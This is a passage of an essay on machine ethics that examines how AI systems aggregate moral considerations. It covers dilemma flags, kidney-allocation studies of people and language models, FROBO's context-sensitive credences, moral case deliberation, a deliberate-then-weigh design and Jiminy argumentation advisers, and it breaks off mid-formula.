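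Some philosophers deny that genuine dilemmas exist. Kant held that two obligations can never conflict. R. M. Hare thought that conflicts arise between the simple rules people learn, and that careful enough thinking would show which act is right. A common argument against genuine dilemmas starts with a doctor who ought to treat Ana and ought to treat Ben, but has time for only one. If it follows that she ought to treat both, and if people ought to do only what they can, then she can treat both, which contradicts the starting assumption. Williams denied that two separate obligations imply a single obligation to do both.

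Philosophers dispute whether someone can face a choice in which every option is wrong. Statman's definition, as Yaacov reports it, requires only that every option involve a morally significant loss, and Kant or Hare could accept that such cases occur. A designer can build a machine that recognises losses without settling the dispute. For example, Ben's family may be owed an explanation even if the doctor did nothing wrong.

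### Why a ranking cannot show a dilemma

Suppose a care robot has time to visit one of two residents, and each option gets a score for each resident. Visiting Ada scores (9, 1) and visiting Bruno scores (1, 9), because each enjoys a visit and neither much minds missing one. With equal weights, both options total 10, so the robot can pick either.

On another day, Ada and Bruno are both struggling to breathe, and the robot has one oxygen cylinder. Whoever gets it will survive with slight lasting harm, and the other will die. The options score (−1, −9) and (−9, −1), so their totals tie again at −10.

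The oxygen scores are the visit scores, each minus 10. This leaves the order of the options and the gaps between them unchanged, so a system that uses only the ranking treats the two cases alike. Maximising the lowest score doesn't distinguish them either, because the options still tie.

Some aggregation methods remove the difference between an ordinary conflict and a moral dilemma before they combine anything. If the numbers came from two moral theories instead, variance normalisation would turn both pairs into (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Learning from forced choices has a similar limit. Visitors to the Moral Machine could only click on the outcome they preferred, so adding 10 to every outcome's score would not change the predicted clicks.

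### Can a system flag dilemmas?

A designer could reply that the system should keep the original scores and warn people when the scores suggest a dilemma. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) turns several explanations of why people decline to choose into mathematical rules, three of which could trigger the warning. The table applies these three rules to the two cases above and to a third, in which two crash victims will each lose a foot if surgeons operate and die if they don't. Operating scores (−6, −6) and not operating scores (−9, −9).

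| Flag the case if | Visit | Oxygen | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The totals are within 1 point of each other | yes | yes | no |
| Every total is below 0 | no | yes | yes |
| Neither option is better for both people | yes | yes | no |

Two options can have similar totals whether both are good or both are bad. The threshold of 0 separates the oxygen case from the visits case, but it also flags the surgery case, where there is misfortune but no conflict because both victims are better off with the operation. A system that requires both a negative total and a conflict between the two people flags only the oxygen case.

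This combined flag works quite well here, but it depends on what a score of 0 means. The oxygen scores compare each outcome with good health. If they instead compared each outcome with the robot doing nothing and both residents dying, the same options would score (8, 0) and (0, 8). No score would be negative, so the flag would disappear, although the residents' situation would be the same.

Whether the system flags a dilemma also depends on which options it is given. If opening the window scores (2, −6) and leaving it shut scores (−6, 2), the system flags a dilemma. Adding the option of using a fan, which scores (2, 0), removes the flag, so the apparent dilemma resulted from an incomplete list of options.

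Disagreement between moral perspectives is another possible signal of a dilemma, but it can miss the worst cases. McElfresh and colleagues mention *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children he will kill, and will kill both if she refuses. Utilitarianism and a duty-based theory might each give no reason to prefer one child over the other. The theories would then agree, and a system that checked only for disagreement would flag nothing. The same system could still flag a decision about which of two worthy charities should get a small donation.

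### Machines that register moral uncertainty

*Computer Says I Don't Know* builds moral disagreement into the system by grouping people into classes with different moral preferences. A statistical model uses people's choices to estimate the size of each class and how much its members value each option. The class sizes then serve as credences in a weighted sum. Martinho and colleagues illustrate the method with two imagined AI systems that choose transport policies for a society, one morally certain and the other morally uncertain. The two systems sometimes choose different policies.

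This shows that allowing for moral disagreement can change a decision. But the weighted sum still gives each policy a single total, so despite the paper's title, the formula cannot output "I don't know". Suppose 60% of people value a new road at 2 and the other 40% value it at −4. Its total is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−4) = −0.4. A road that everyone dislikes slightly, valuing it at −0.4, gets the same total.

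A designer could use the separate class values to flag the divisive road. The flag would show that people disagree, but not whether anyone faces a serious loss. Yaacov separates uncertainty from dilemmas for a related reason. A person can understand a case fully and still reach a judgment that is "not a knockout but a decision on points", because no option clearly dominates.

Even when a flag is accurate, the system or a person still has to find the fan, choose who gets the oxygen and record what the robot's owners owe the other resident's family. The flag could prompt a system to reason more fully or call a human, if there is time. In a service that allocates scarce organs, almost every decision would raise the flag, so the staff would need a policy for dilemmas more than a warning about them.

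### People who would rather flip a coin

McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, number of dependent children and daily alcohol consumption before diagnosis. They also read that a patient who did not get the kidney would probably die within a year, so nearly every pair was a dilemma by Statman's definition.

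One group of 62 people saw 15 pairs of patients and, for each pair, could choose either patient or "flip a coin". Another group of 60 saw the same pairs but had to choose a patient. The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. The number of people who chose it ranged from 7 on one pair to 35 on another.

Forced choices are evidence against the common assumption among researchers that people decline to choose only when the options seem about equal. People who did not have the option to flip a coin gave the kidney to the more popular patient 83% of the time. Among those who had the option, the figure is 77% if the coin-flip answers are split evenly between the patients. McElfresh and colleagues found that the two groups' results differed by more than chance would explain.

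If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose. Many of these people probably preferred one patient but didn't want that preference to decide who lived. On the pair with 35 coin-flip answers, 54 of the 60 people who weren't offered a coin flip chose the same patient.

In a larger study, 132 people each judged 40 randomly generated pairs of patients with the option of flipping a coin, and 106 used that option at least once. McElfresh and colleagues looked for the rule that best fitted each person's answers. For 29 people, it was to flip when the patients seemed similar, for 22 when both had strong claims, and for eight when both had weak claims. A small neural network fitted 30 people best, but it does not explain why they hesitated.

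Each fit used only 20 answers, so these counts are rough. They still suggest that participants used the coin for different reasons. Flipping when both patients have strong claims comes closest to recognising a dilemma, but many participants seem to have used the coin mainly to break ties.

### Language models that rarely choose the coin

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave choices of this kind to nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may behave differently.

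In the basic test, each model answered each of 14 pairs 60 times, without a coin option. People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, while the models' reported rates ranged from 0.2% for Llama to 6% for Claude. This doesn't prove the models were overconfident, because one person with firm views would also give the same answers 60 times.

The coin option is a better test of hesitation, and the models rarely chose it. Claude chose it most often, but much less than people did. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording affected Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision stayed rare.

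Making the models' output more random didn't produce sensible hesitation either. At the highest setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin but also often wrote gibberish.

Some models may hesitate so rarely because they decide by a single attribute. In another test, with eight patient profiles, both DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient regardless of drinking or health. People also tended to favour the young, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. If a model always prioritises youth, the other attributes create no conflict when the patients' ages differ.

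### Training models to hesitate

Dickerson and colleagues next tried to change the models' behaviour by fine-tuning them, or training them further on new examples. They trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, 3,960 in all, and tested them on each person's remaining ten. With the coin option included, the models predicted people's answers more accurately after training.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
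|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.4% | 56.4% |

None of the four chose the coin before training, but all of them did so fairly often afterwards. More than 60% of their coin answers were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the four missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

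This may be little better than chance. If people chose the coin in about 30% of answers, as in the smaller study, about 70% of the coin answers from a model that chose the coin at random would be in cases where the person had chosen a patient. The models also couldn't have predicted every answer correctly, because they were given descriptions of the patients but not of the people answering. When two people respond differently to similar patients, a model without information to distinguish those people has to get one of them wrong.

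Dickerson and colleagues tested whether models could adapt to individuals by showing them 20 of a person's decisions and asking them to predict the other 20. The examples helped little. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 47% to 54%, while GPT-4o fell from 48% to 44%. A decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, reached 71% when fitted to the same 20 decisions.

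People's answers therefore follow patterns that a simple program can partly learn. To predict when its staff would hesitate, a hospital might do better to fit a small model to their past decisions than to ask a chatbot whether it is undecided. Dickerson and colleagues also recommend that advice systems show several plausible answers and how often people chose each. For the pair that drew the most coin-flip answers, a doctor would then see that 22 people chose one patient, 5 chose the other and 35 chose to flip a coin.

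## Weights, options and goals fixed before the case is understood

In the kidney studies, every participant saw the same few facts about each patient and the same short list of answers. Aggregating systems work within similar limits. Before the combining rule runs, someone has decided which features of a case count, which options to compare, how much weight each consideration gets and what task the system should perform. Even a good rule does not correct a mistake in any of these decisions.

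Suppose a care home uses a weighted sum to decide whether staff should take away the sweets that a resident with diabetes keeps in her room. Health has a weight of 3 and autonomy a weight of 2. Removing the sweets scores 6 for health and −5 for autonomy, which gives a weighted total of 8. Leaving them scores −4 and 5, which gives −2, so the system recommends removing them. The table shows what happens when someone corrects one input at a time.

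| Correction | Remove | Leave | New option | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | −2 | – | Remove |
| Add a missing feature | −2 | 8 | – | Leave |
| Add a missing option | 8 | −2 | 17 | New option |
| Change a weight | −4 | 6 | – | Leave |

The addition is correct in every row. The missing feature is company, because neighbours drop in for the sweets. It has a weight of 2 and scores −5 if the sweets are removed and 5 if they stay. The missing option is to swap most of the sweets for sugar-free ones with her agreement, which scores 3 for health and 4 for autonomy. The weight of health drops to 1 because she has only weeks to live, so long-term damage matters less.

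The table doesn't show whether the task is mistaken. The totals are still 8 and −2 even if the manager wants the sweets gone only to improve the home's figures before an inspection.

### A robot with two burning rooms

Yaacov argues that a system that keeps using weights it learned earlier can fail even when its scoring is correct, because it has misunderstood what it is scoring. Szabo and Modgil try to address part of this problem by letting the situation change the weights. People usually reveal their moral credences in simplified scenarios, such as those of the Moral Machine, which leave out how much time, information and computing power the machine will have when it acts.

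Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can fight the fire in only one of two rooms. The left room holds a large stock of insulin, and many people with diabetes may die without it if the blockade continues. In the right room is an unconscious patient who will die unless FROBO helps. FROBO has one duty-based rule, to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, which favours the right room. Its utilitarian calculation favours the left, because FROBO predicts that the blockade will last. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end fairly soon, but FROBO lacks the time and computing power for one.

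The utilitarian verdict on the left room is therefore unreliable, while both theories are reliable about the right room. To represent this, Szabo and Modgil replace the single list of credences with a *credence profile*, which has a separate list for each option. A *contextual feature* g(x, t) is a number above 0 and up to 1 that represents how well theory t can evaluate option x in the circumstances. They offer two ways to combine these numbers with the original credence c(t):

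prod: cₓ(t) = α · g₁(x, t) · … · gₘ(x, t) · c(t)

mini: cₓ(t) = α · min(g₁(x, t), …, gₘ(x, t), c(t))

Here cₓ(t) is the adjusted credence in theory t for option x, m is the number of contextual features, and α makes the credences for each option add up to 1. The first method multiplies the values together, so a high value can partly make up for a low one. The second uses only the lowest value. FROBO then calculates expected choiceworthiness as usual, but with separate credences for each option.

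FROBO starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the duty-based theory. Its only contextual feature is resource limits, which is 0.1 for utilitarianism in the left room and 1 everywhere else. The calculation with the mini method is as follows.

| | Left: credence | Left: score | Right: credence | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Duty-based theory | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 3 |
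| Total | | 0.2 | | 1.2 |

FROBO goes to the patient, but it would have done so without the adjustment, because the original credences already favour the right room by 1.2 to 0.6. The adjustment would change the choice if the duty-based theory scored the right room at 1 instead of 3. The original credences would then favour the insulin by 0.6 to 0.4, and the adjusted ones would favour the patient by 0.4 to 0.2.

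Resource limits are one of four contextual factors that Szabo and Modgil discuss. Another is uncertainty about distant consequences, which gives a reason to trust consequentialist theories less. A third is novelty, which gives a reason to trust rules less. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park wasn't written with ambulances in mind. The fourth is whether an act goes beyond what duty requires, which can depend on what else the agent could do.

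### When every theory prefers the other room

Szabo and Modgil prove that using separate credences for each option can violate the *weak Pareto principle*, the condition in Arrow's theorem that the combined ranking must follow every unanimous preference.

Their example replaces the duty-based theory with two-level utilitarianism, under which FROBO follows rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. A rule about saving lives covers the patient, but no rule covers the insulin. FROBO now has so little computing power that all its calculations of consequences get a reliability of 0.1, and only the rule gets 1. The prod method gives these results.

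| | Left: credence | Left: score | Right: credence | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories score the left room exactly 1 point higher than the right, so the left room would win by 1 point with any single set of credences, but it loses with separate credences.

The proof generalises this example. Both theories prefer the left room, but two-level utilitarianism gives the right room a 3, higher than the 1 act utilitarianism gives the left. If the right room's total depends mostly on the 3 and the left room's mostly on the 1, the right room gets the higher total. This can happen whenever one theory scores the worse option higher than another theory scores the better one, as long as the context can shift the credences far enough. Szabo and Modgil show that with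 both prod and mini, the context can shift the credences to any values between 0 and 1.

They argue that the result is not a problem, because it is a version of Simpson's paradox. In their account of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in every department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. Suppose an easy department admits 80% of women and 70% of men, and a hard one admits 30% of women and 20% of men. If 20 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men apply to the easy department and the rest apply to the hard one, 40 women and 60 men get in. In FROBO's case, the theories correspond to the departments, the rooms to women and men, and the credences to the share of each group applying to each department.

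The comparison with Berkeley explains how the reversal arises, but it doesn't show that FROBO should act on it. The overall figures there were misleading, and the department figures were the better guide to whether the university treated women worse. By the same reasoning, FROBO should trust the theory-by-theory comparison, which favours the insulin.

Szabo and Modgil could defend the reversal by pointing out that the theories' agreement means little, since both favor the insulin because of the same doubtful forecast. That would be a good reason to discount the left room, but their formula doesn't discount it. Both theories have a reliability of 0.1 there, so scaling the credences to add up to 1 cancels the doubt, and the left room keeps its original total of 2.2. The totals would be the same if the forecast were perfectly reliable. The right room wins only because FROBO discounts act utilitarianism's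 low score for it as unreliable and shifts weight to the theory that scores it at 3, even though that theory alone still favors the left room.

The reversal also depends on details that have no obvious moral meaning. With mini instead of prod, the same inputs give 2.5 for the left room and 2.4 for the right, so FROBO goes for the insulin. Subtracting 3 from both scores under two-level utilitarianism would leave their order unchanged, but with prod the totals would become 1 and 0, and FROBO would choose the left room.

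FROBO can account for the doubtful forecast without giving up the Pareto principle. Suppose it assigns a one-half chance to the blockade ending soon, in which case the insulin has no special value. The left room's scores then fall by half, to 0.5 and 2. Saving the patient now scores higher under two-level utilitarianism, so the theories no longer agree. With the original credences, the left room scores 1.1 overall and the right room 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient.

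A weighted sum that uses the same positive credences for every option always satisfies weak Pareto, so the theorem doesn't rule out aggregation. A designer can still change those credences from one situation to the next. Weights that ignore context are still a fault, as the first FROBO case shows, but fixing it doesn't require a different set of weights for each room. Szabo and Modgil present prod and mini as simple examples and do not claim that people adjust their credences this way or that machines ought to.

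### What discussion brings to light

FROBO at least has information about what is in each room, but in many real cases nobody has yet noticed the feature that matters most. Yaacov points to moral case deliberation, a method of ethics support in Dutch healthcare, to show that discussion can uncover such features. A group of care staff, sometimes with relatives or former patients, spends an hour or two discussing a real case that troubles one of them. A trained facilitator asks questions but gives no advice.

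*Developing a 'moral compass tool' based on moral case deliberations* (Hartman, Metselaar and colleagues, 2019), the paper Yaacov relies on, mostly sets out the theory behind a tool for care staff. One of its examples shows how hard it can be to define a feature in advance. A care worker sees a colleague treating clients disrespectfully and wonders what collegiality requires. Collegiality counts against reporting her if it means loyalty, but in favour of confronting her if it means honest criticism. Anyone using a scoring system with a column headed "collegiality" would need to know which meaning applies before choosing even a plus or a minus.

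The evidence is in an earlier study, *Developing an ethics support tool for dealing with dilemmas around client autonomy* (Hartman, Metselaar and colleagues, 2018). It analysed 28 sessions held in 2013 and 2014 at one large long-term care organisation, using full transcripts of 10 and summary reports of the other 18. Client autonomy came up in 25 of the sessions, often in discussions of whether to follow a client's wishes or intervene for the client's own good.

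Some groups realised that they knew too little about what the client valued and would have to ask. In others, staff could not grant a client's wish but found another way to honour the value behind it. One participant thought safety was important but admitted they would hate having two supervisors along on a first date. Some participants had felt responsible for everything in a client's life and came to see that they weren't. Others recognised only after the session that a situation they had considered merely difficult was a moral one.

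The options changed too. Groups often looked for a middle ground instead of choosing between the two original actions. Sometimes the dilemma disappeared because its assumptions had changed. One strategy was to have a colleague intervene so that the client's usual carer could keep the client's trust.

These findings show that discussion can change what people take a case to be about, but not how often it does or whether the decisions were better. Hartman and colleagues give no counts for most of these changes and describe no comparison group, such as staff who thought about the same cases alone. Members of the research team facilitated 24 of the 28 sessions, and their purpose was to design a tool, not to measure an effect. Participants also chose cases they already had doubts about, which were probably more open to rethinking than routine ones.

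Other research on the method doesn't fill this gap. *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel* (Rasoal, Skovdahl and colleagues, 2017) summarises an evaluation by Bert Molewijk and colleagues based on five interviews and 220 questionnaires from 50 sessions. Participants found the sessions very useful, but a participant can enjoy a discussion and still come away with a worse plan. *Impact of moral case deliberation in healthcare settings* (Haan, van Gurp and colleagues, 2018) reviews 25 empirical papers and describes the evidence of actual impact as limited. In 2022, de Snoo-Trimp, van Gurp and Molewijk were still exploring how to define that impact in *Conceptualizing the impact of moral case deliberation*.

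Part of the difficulty is that the method's main purpose, according to *Tragedy in moral case deliberation*, is to bring the participants' perspectives together rather than to find a solution. The Dutch sessions are still useful evidence that a fixed list of features can miss something important, because a few clear instances are enough to show that this happens.

### Launching the balloon

Yaacov illustrates a fixed set of options with the launch of a weather balloon. The balloon would collect valuable data, but launching it from any available site would require destroying a village's only source of clean water. Suppose the data are worth 10 points, and the damage at three sites scores −40, −55 and −60. The totals are −30, −45 and −50, so a system that has to choose a site picks the first.

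Adding "don't launch" with a score of 0 solves this, because that option outscores all three sites. A filter that rules out every site and then calls a human would also work. The example therefore counts only against systems that can't refuse, and most designers could add refusal without changing the combining rule.

Refusal still needs a score, and how it compares with launching depends on what the launch is for. If the data would provide storm warnings worth 50 points, the best site scores 10 and launching there is better than refusing. A designer who gives refusal a fixed penalty, so that the machine doesn't refuse too often, has decided in advance how bad a launch must be before the machine will refuse. With a penalty of −35, the machine launches the balloon and the village loses its water.

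Yaacov separately objects that the moral scoring in systems like the one Dubey and colleagues built affects how an agent pursues a goal, but never whether it should pursue that goal. The retraining reward in Dubey and colleagues' paper supports this objection, because it combines a penalty for departing from the agent's original behaviour with the moral belief in each action, and neither part evaluates the goal.

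The agent can't decline its task, although a large enough moral reward can outweigh the penalty and make it do the task less well, as with the driving agent's extra collisions. The milk robot can only move up, down, left or right. The driving agent can only move left, right or straight ahead, so it can't brake. Because the combined beliefs always add up to 1, at least one of the milk robot's four moves gets a moral reward of 0.25 or more, even if all four are terrible.

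A "stop" action would help with some bad goals but not others. Suppose the milk belongs to a neighbour who needs it for her own baby. Each step across the room is harmless, so a system that judges one move at a time may never choose to stop. The system has to evaluate the whole errand. An aggregating system could do so by scoring "accept the task" and "decline the task" before it starts, provided its description of the task includes whose milk it is.

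Dubey and colleagues intend their method to complement human oversight, so they could fairly reply that deciding whether the robot should go for milk is the job of the person who sends it. This is reasonable in a kitchen, as long as that person means well. Yaacov worries about cases where the person doesn't, since people can want things that are not morally justified.

### Can a designer repair each failure?

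A defender of aggregation can reply that none of these failures is permanent, because the designer can correct a wrong option, feature or weight and run the same rule again. The sweets and balloon examples both support this reply, since adding one row was enough to change the verdict in each.

But adding an option can change how the existing options should count. Szabo and Modgil imagine people judging, in a simulation, that a self-driving car in a tunnel should crash into the wall, probably killing its passenger, to avoid three pedestrians. In the real tunnel, the car could instead slide along the wall, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. They suggest that this third option makes crashing into the wall a sacrifice beyond what duty requires, so the utilitarian case for crashing should get less weight than it did in the simulation. A designer who adds the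 third option therefore also needs to change the weights.

A longer list of features helps when the omissions are common. Hartman and colleagues turned their 28 sessions into a 23-page booklet of questions for care staff about what matters to the client, to themselves and to others involved, with a list of values that often come up. Staff who use it are less likely to forget the family or the long term. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that, because the booklet's content is fixed, it can't introduce a totally new value the way a person in the discussion might. An aggregator with a long feature list has the same limitation, although its options can include asking the client for more information before it acts.

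Context-sensitive weights raise the question of who sets them. Szabo and Modgil stipulate a value of 0.1 for FROBO's forecast. In the version where the duty-based theory scores the right room at 1, FROBO chooses the insulin if the forecast's reliability is above about 0.44 and the patient if it is below. With mini instead of prod, the threshold is about 0.27. A robot may detect that it is short of time, but judging whether to give its forecast 0.3 or 0.5 could require some of the analysis it has no time for. Because the context can turn any starting credences into almost any others, whoever sets the contextual features can also override the public's survey answers.

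Szabo and Modgil think conversation could be a better source of weights. In their example, Sally is planning a holiday with PAL, an assistant built on a language model. After learning the carbon footprint of each trip, she prefers Malaga to Lanzarote. PAL reminds her that she has previously favoured better-value hotels, which would mean choosing Lanzarote. She replies that the weather will be gorgeous in both places, so she will hardly be in the hotel, and sustainability matters more to her this time. PAL stores what it has learned for future trips. If it stores only the new weight and not her reason, it will give her bad advice when she plans a trip where rain will keep her indoors.

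## Systems that deliberate before they weigh

PAL, the holiday assistant, changes a weight because Sally explains why her priorities have changed. Yaacov proposes a system that would do this kind of rethinking itself, using language models to examine a case from several moral perspectives before weighing anything. He calls the design a "conceptual sketch" and reports no implementation or test.

### From a moral map to a decision

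Suppose a care-home resident with dementia, Mrs Lindqvist, keeps walking out at night, and the manager asks the system whether to lock her door. (The example is invented, but the steps are Yaacov's.)

Yaacov assumes that the system has already recognised the situation as morally significant, and he admits that this skips a hard problem. The system then draws a *moral map*, a short description of who is affected and what is at stake. Here the map might list Mrs Lindqvist, her family and the night staff, and note the conflict between her safety and her freedom to move. Yaacov leaves open what makes a map complete enough and how the system should tell relevant features from incidental ones.

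A *moral threshold* controls which arguments the system may use. It would exclude the argument that Mrs Lindqvist's wishes don't matter because she has dementia, but admit the argument that a locked door frightens her.

The system next looks for a way to resolve the conflict by integration, compromise or compensation. One candidate is a door alarm, so that someone can walk with her. While evaluating the candidates, the system asks questions to test its assumptions and adds the answers to the map. If it asks why she goes out at that hour, her daughter might explain that her mother worked nights in a bakery for thirty years and wakes at three expecting to start a shift. A night worker could then let her help lay the breakfast tables, which would remove the need to lock anything.

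If no solution is good enough, the system expands the map as far as it can. Suppose only one worker is on duty and the home is beside a fast road. The larger map would include more facts and moral considerations, including how far anyone could repair each loss. The home can fence the garden within a month and apologise for the locked door, but it cannot undo a road accident.

Finally, the system compares the contributory reasons, which count for or against an option without settling the matter on their own, and chooses the option with the strongest overall support. Yaacov suggests using credences to represent how much each reason should count, rather than how likely a theory is to be true.

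This deliberation takes too long if Mrs Lindqvist is already at the kerb. Yaacov therefore adds a faster "intuitive" model that learns to approximate the slow system's results, much as engineers train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. It could learn from finished moral maps, descriptions of situations, or both. He thinks the same training might suit narrow jobs such as surgical triage, where situations vary less.

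The fast model learns by imitation, which Yaacov criticises in older machine ethics. He can reply that the fast model's teacher has reasons for its verdicts, but the fast model cannot state them. Yaacov wants the slow system to reconstruct the reasoning behind a fast decision afterwards. The reconstruction would show why the slow system would have made that choice, but the fast model may have made it because of some surface feature of the scene. If the slow system would have chosen differently, its own reasoning cannot justify the decision.

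### The weighing returns

The main objection to this design is that its last step is an aggregation. The system combines reasons of different kinds into one choice, using weights learned from patterns in a community's past moral choices. Yaacov faults the IBM system for applying weights that it learned before anyone understood the case, and his own system seems open to the same charge.

The problem appears in the case of Mrs Lindqvist's bakery, where deliberation has produced a new consideration, the value of letting someone keep up a working habit that she believes is still her job. The community's past choices may include nothing like it. The system could treat it as a case of a familiar consideration, such as freedom, and use that weight, but this would lose what was particular about it. Or the system could set a new weight, which no past choices would support. Yaacov wants weights that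 depend on context, and a language model may well extend them sensibly to a new case. But he doesn't explain how it would do so, and he lists the handling of close or contested weights among his open questions.

The earlier steps are still useful because they can produce a resolution that leaves nothing to weigh. Even when they don't, they give the final step a better list of features and options, which can change the verdict, as it did for the resident with the sweets.

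The threshold can also exclude a reason entirely, whereas a reason given a small weight can still prevail if enough people hold it. Imagine a council deciding whether to approve a prayer hall. Fifty worshippers would gain 4 points each, for a total of 200. Three thousand residents would lose 0.1 points each because they dislike the religion, for a total of −300. A plain sum gives −100, so the hall is rejected. If the threshold excludes that dislike as a reason, the sum is 200 and the hall is approved. This depends on the system interpreting the arguments correctly, since a hostile resident can complain about parking instead.

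So the objection defeats any claim that deliberation replaces aggregation. It is much weaker against the view that a system should deliberate before it aggregates, and Yaacov's criticism of the existing systems requires only that view.

### Who sets the threshold?

Yaacov's developers would create the threshold in two stages. They would first train the language model on philosophical writing about ethics, leaving out work that accepts relativism, the view that moral claims hold only relative to a culture or person. They would then train it on cases in which a respectable principle leads to an indefensible conclusion. Act utilitarianism, for example, might support killing one person for organs that would save five, and loyalty to compatriots might support discrimination against everyone else. The system should learn from such cases to spot similar failures in new situations.

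Local communities can adjust the system within these limits. A country may rank merit above equality, because Yaacov considers both priorities reasonable. People in a high-crime area may accept less privacy in return for safety. But the system would reject a local view that undocumented immigrants have no basic rights.

Someone has to choose the books and the cases, and Yaacov leaves the choice of books to a separate analysis. He also leaves open whether experts, laypeople or both should supply the judgments that the system learns its local weights from. Learning weights from a community's choices is social aggregation whoever supplies the judgments, so the question of whose views count arises here too.

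The hardest cases are those near the threshold. Yaacov thinks the threshold must exclude refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, even though deontology can support the refusal. This would rule out, before any discussion, the considered view of a philosopher who believes that nobody may ever kill an innocent person. The organ case sets a limit in the other direction, since the threshold also excludes killing one person there to save five. The two cases differ in more than numbers, but a designer still has to decide what the system may argue when killing one person would save a hundred, or ten thousand.

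Yaacov could answer that every moral system excludes something, and that one with no limits would have to consider the case for persecution. That is right, but it makes the threshold a moral position that needs its own defence. A trained threshold would also be hard to inspect because, unlike MedEthEx's four conditions, it is not written out. A hospital would have to test it with cases and ask to see the arguments it excluded.

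### A council of stakeholders

A design from formal logic shows more exactly how much argument can settle. Its adviser, called a Jiminy after Pinocchio's cricket, represents each stakeholder in a machine's behaviour by a set of norms. The adviser builds arguments from these norms and works out which arguments can be accepted together.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) presented the first version, using the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The legal norms imply that the house should alert the police. The parents' norms imply that it should tell the parents and not the police. The manufacturer does not want to report customers unless the law requires it, and the teenager adds that medical use is not illegal.

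If the use is medical, the teenager's argument defeats the inference from smoking to illegality. That removes the case for calling the police, so the house doesn't call them. If an observation shows that the use is recreational, the teenager's argument fails and the conflict remains. In both cases, the house uses one fact to decide whether the teenager's argument holds, and it doesn't count how many stakeholders are on each side.

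For the conflict that remains, Liao and colleagues rank the values behind the arguments, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. They then need a rule for comparing sets of values. With this ranking, their "democratic" rule amounts to comparing the highest value on each side, so legality wins and the house calls the police. Their "elitist" rule amounts to comparing the lowest, which is health on both sides, so the result is a tie. Argument has narrowed the disagreement, but resolving the rest still takes a combining rule.

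*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) drops the fixed ranking because the stakeholders may never agree on one. Its example is a smart speaker that overhears a possible threat to many lives. The table gives the main arguments.

| Stakeholder | Fact | What the speaker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The manufacturer made the speaker | Comply with the law |
| Household | The speaker collects data | Protect privacy |
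| Household | The data reveal a threat | Report the threat |
| Manufacturer | The data reveal a threat | Collect data without permission |

One argument defeats another when their conclusions clash and the second has no higher priority. The Jiminy looks for the largest sets of arguments that do not clash with each other and that defeat any outside argument that attacks them. If these sets still contain conflicting obligations, it moves to the next of four levels.

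1. It considers each stakeholder alone. In this model privacy defeats reporting but reporting doesn't defeat privacy, so the household recommends privacy. The law recommends compliance and the manufacturer recommends collecting data, and each of the three recommendations conflicts with the other two.
2. It pools the arguments. Two sets survive. One protects privacy. The other collects data and reports the threat, because the manufacturer's argument defeats the privacy argument that was blocking the report.
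3. It pools the norms, so that an argument can draw on more than one stakeholder. The manufacturer accepts that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and the law requires businesses there to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. Together these norms produce an argument against collecting data without permission that neither stakeholder had alone.
4. It applies its own rules about which stakeholder is most competent to settle the dilemma.

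In this example, pooling expertise adds a good argument but does not produce agreement. By the paper's definitions, the third level leaves three sets, one more than before. One protects privacy and complies with the GDPR, another complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat, and the last collects data and reports the threat.

The fourth level therefore determines whether the speaker reports the threat. It does so if the Jiminy's rules put the law first, and keeps quiet to protect privacy if they put the household first. Liao and colleagues take these rules as given and say that their source depends on the domain. Somebody has to write the rules, which settle the conflicts that argument cannot, as Yaacov's final weighing does.

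A Jiminy's advantage over Yaacov's system is that anyone with the norms can recompute its result. It can explain a recommendation by listing the arguments against it and what defeated each one. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) makes the similar point that argumentation may make a machine's decisions easier to explain to people.

Its weakness is that stakeholders have to foresee the sensitive situations and write norms for them in advance. How those norms are encoded also matters a good deal. The example treats complying with the law and protecting privacy as contraries, though the GDPR is itself a law that protects privacy. A Jiminy has no way to detect this oddity, whereas a language model might flag it.

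### What depth costs

Both designs need time, and a longer list of considerations leaves less time for thinking about each. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, express this trade-off in a formula. *Breadth*, b, is the number of people or groups that an agent distinguishes plus the number of links between them. *Depth*, H, is the number of steps ahead for which the agent follows the consequences of an action. The agent has a *resource budget*, B, and must satisfy

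αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

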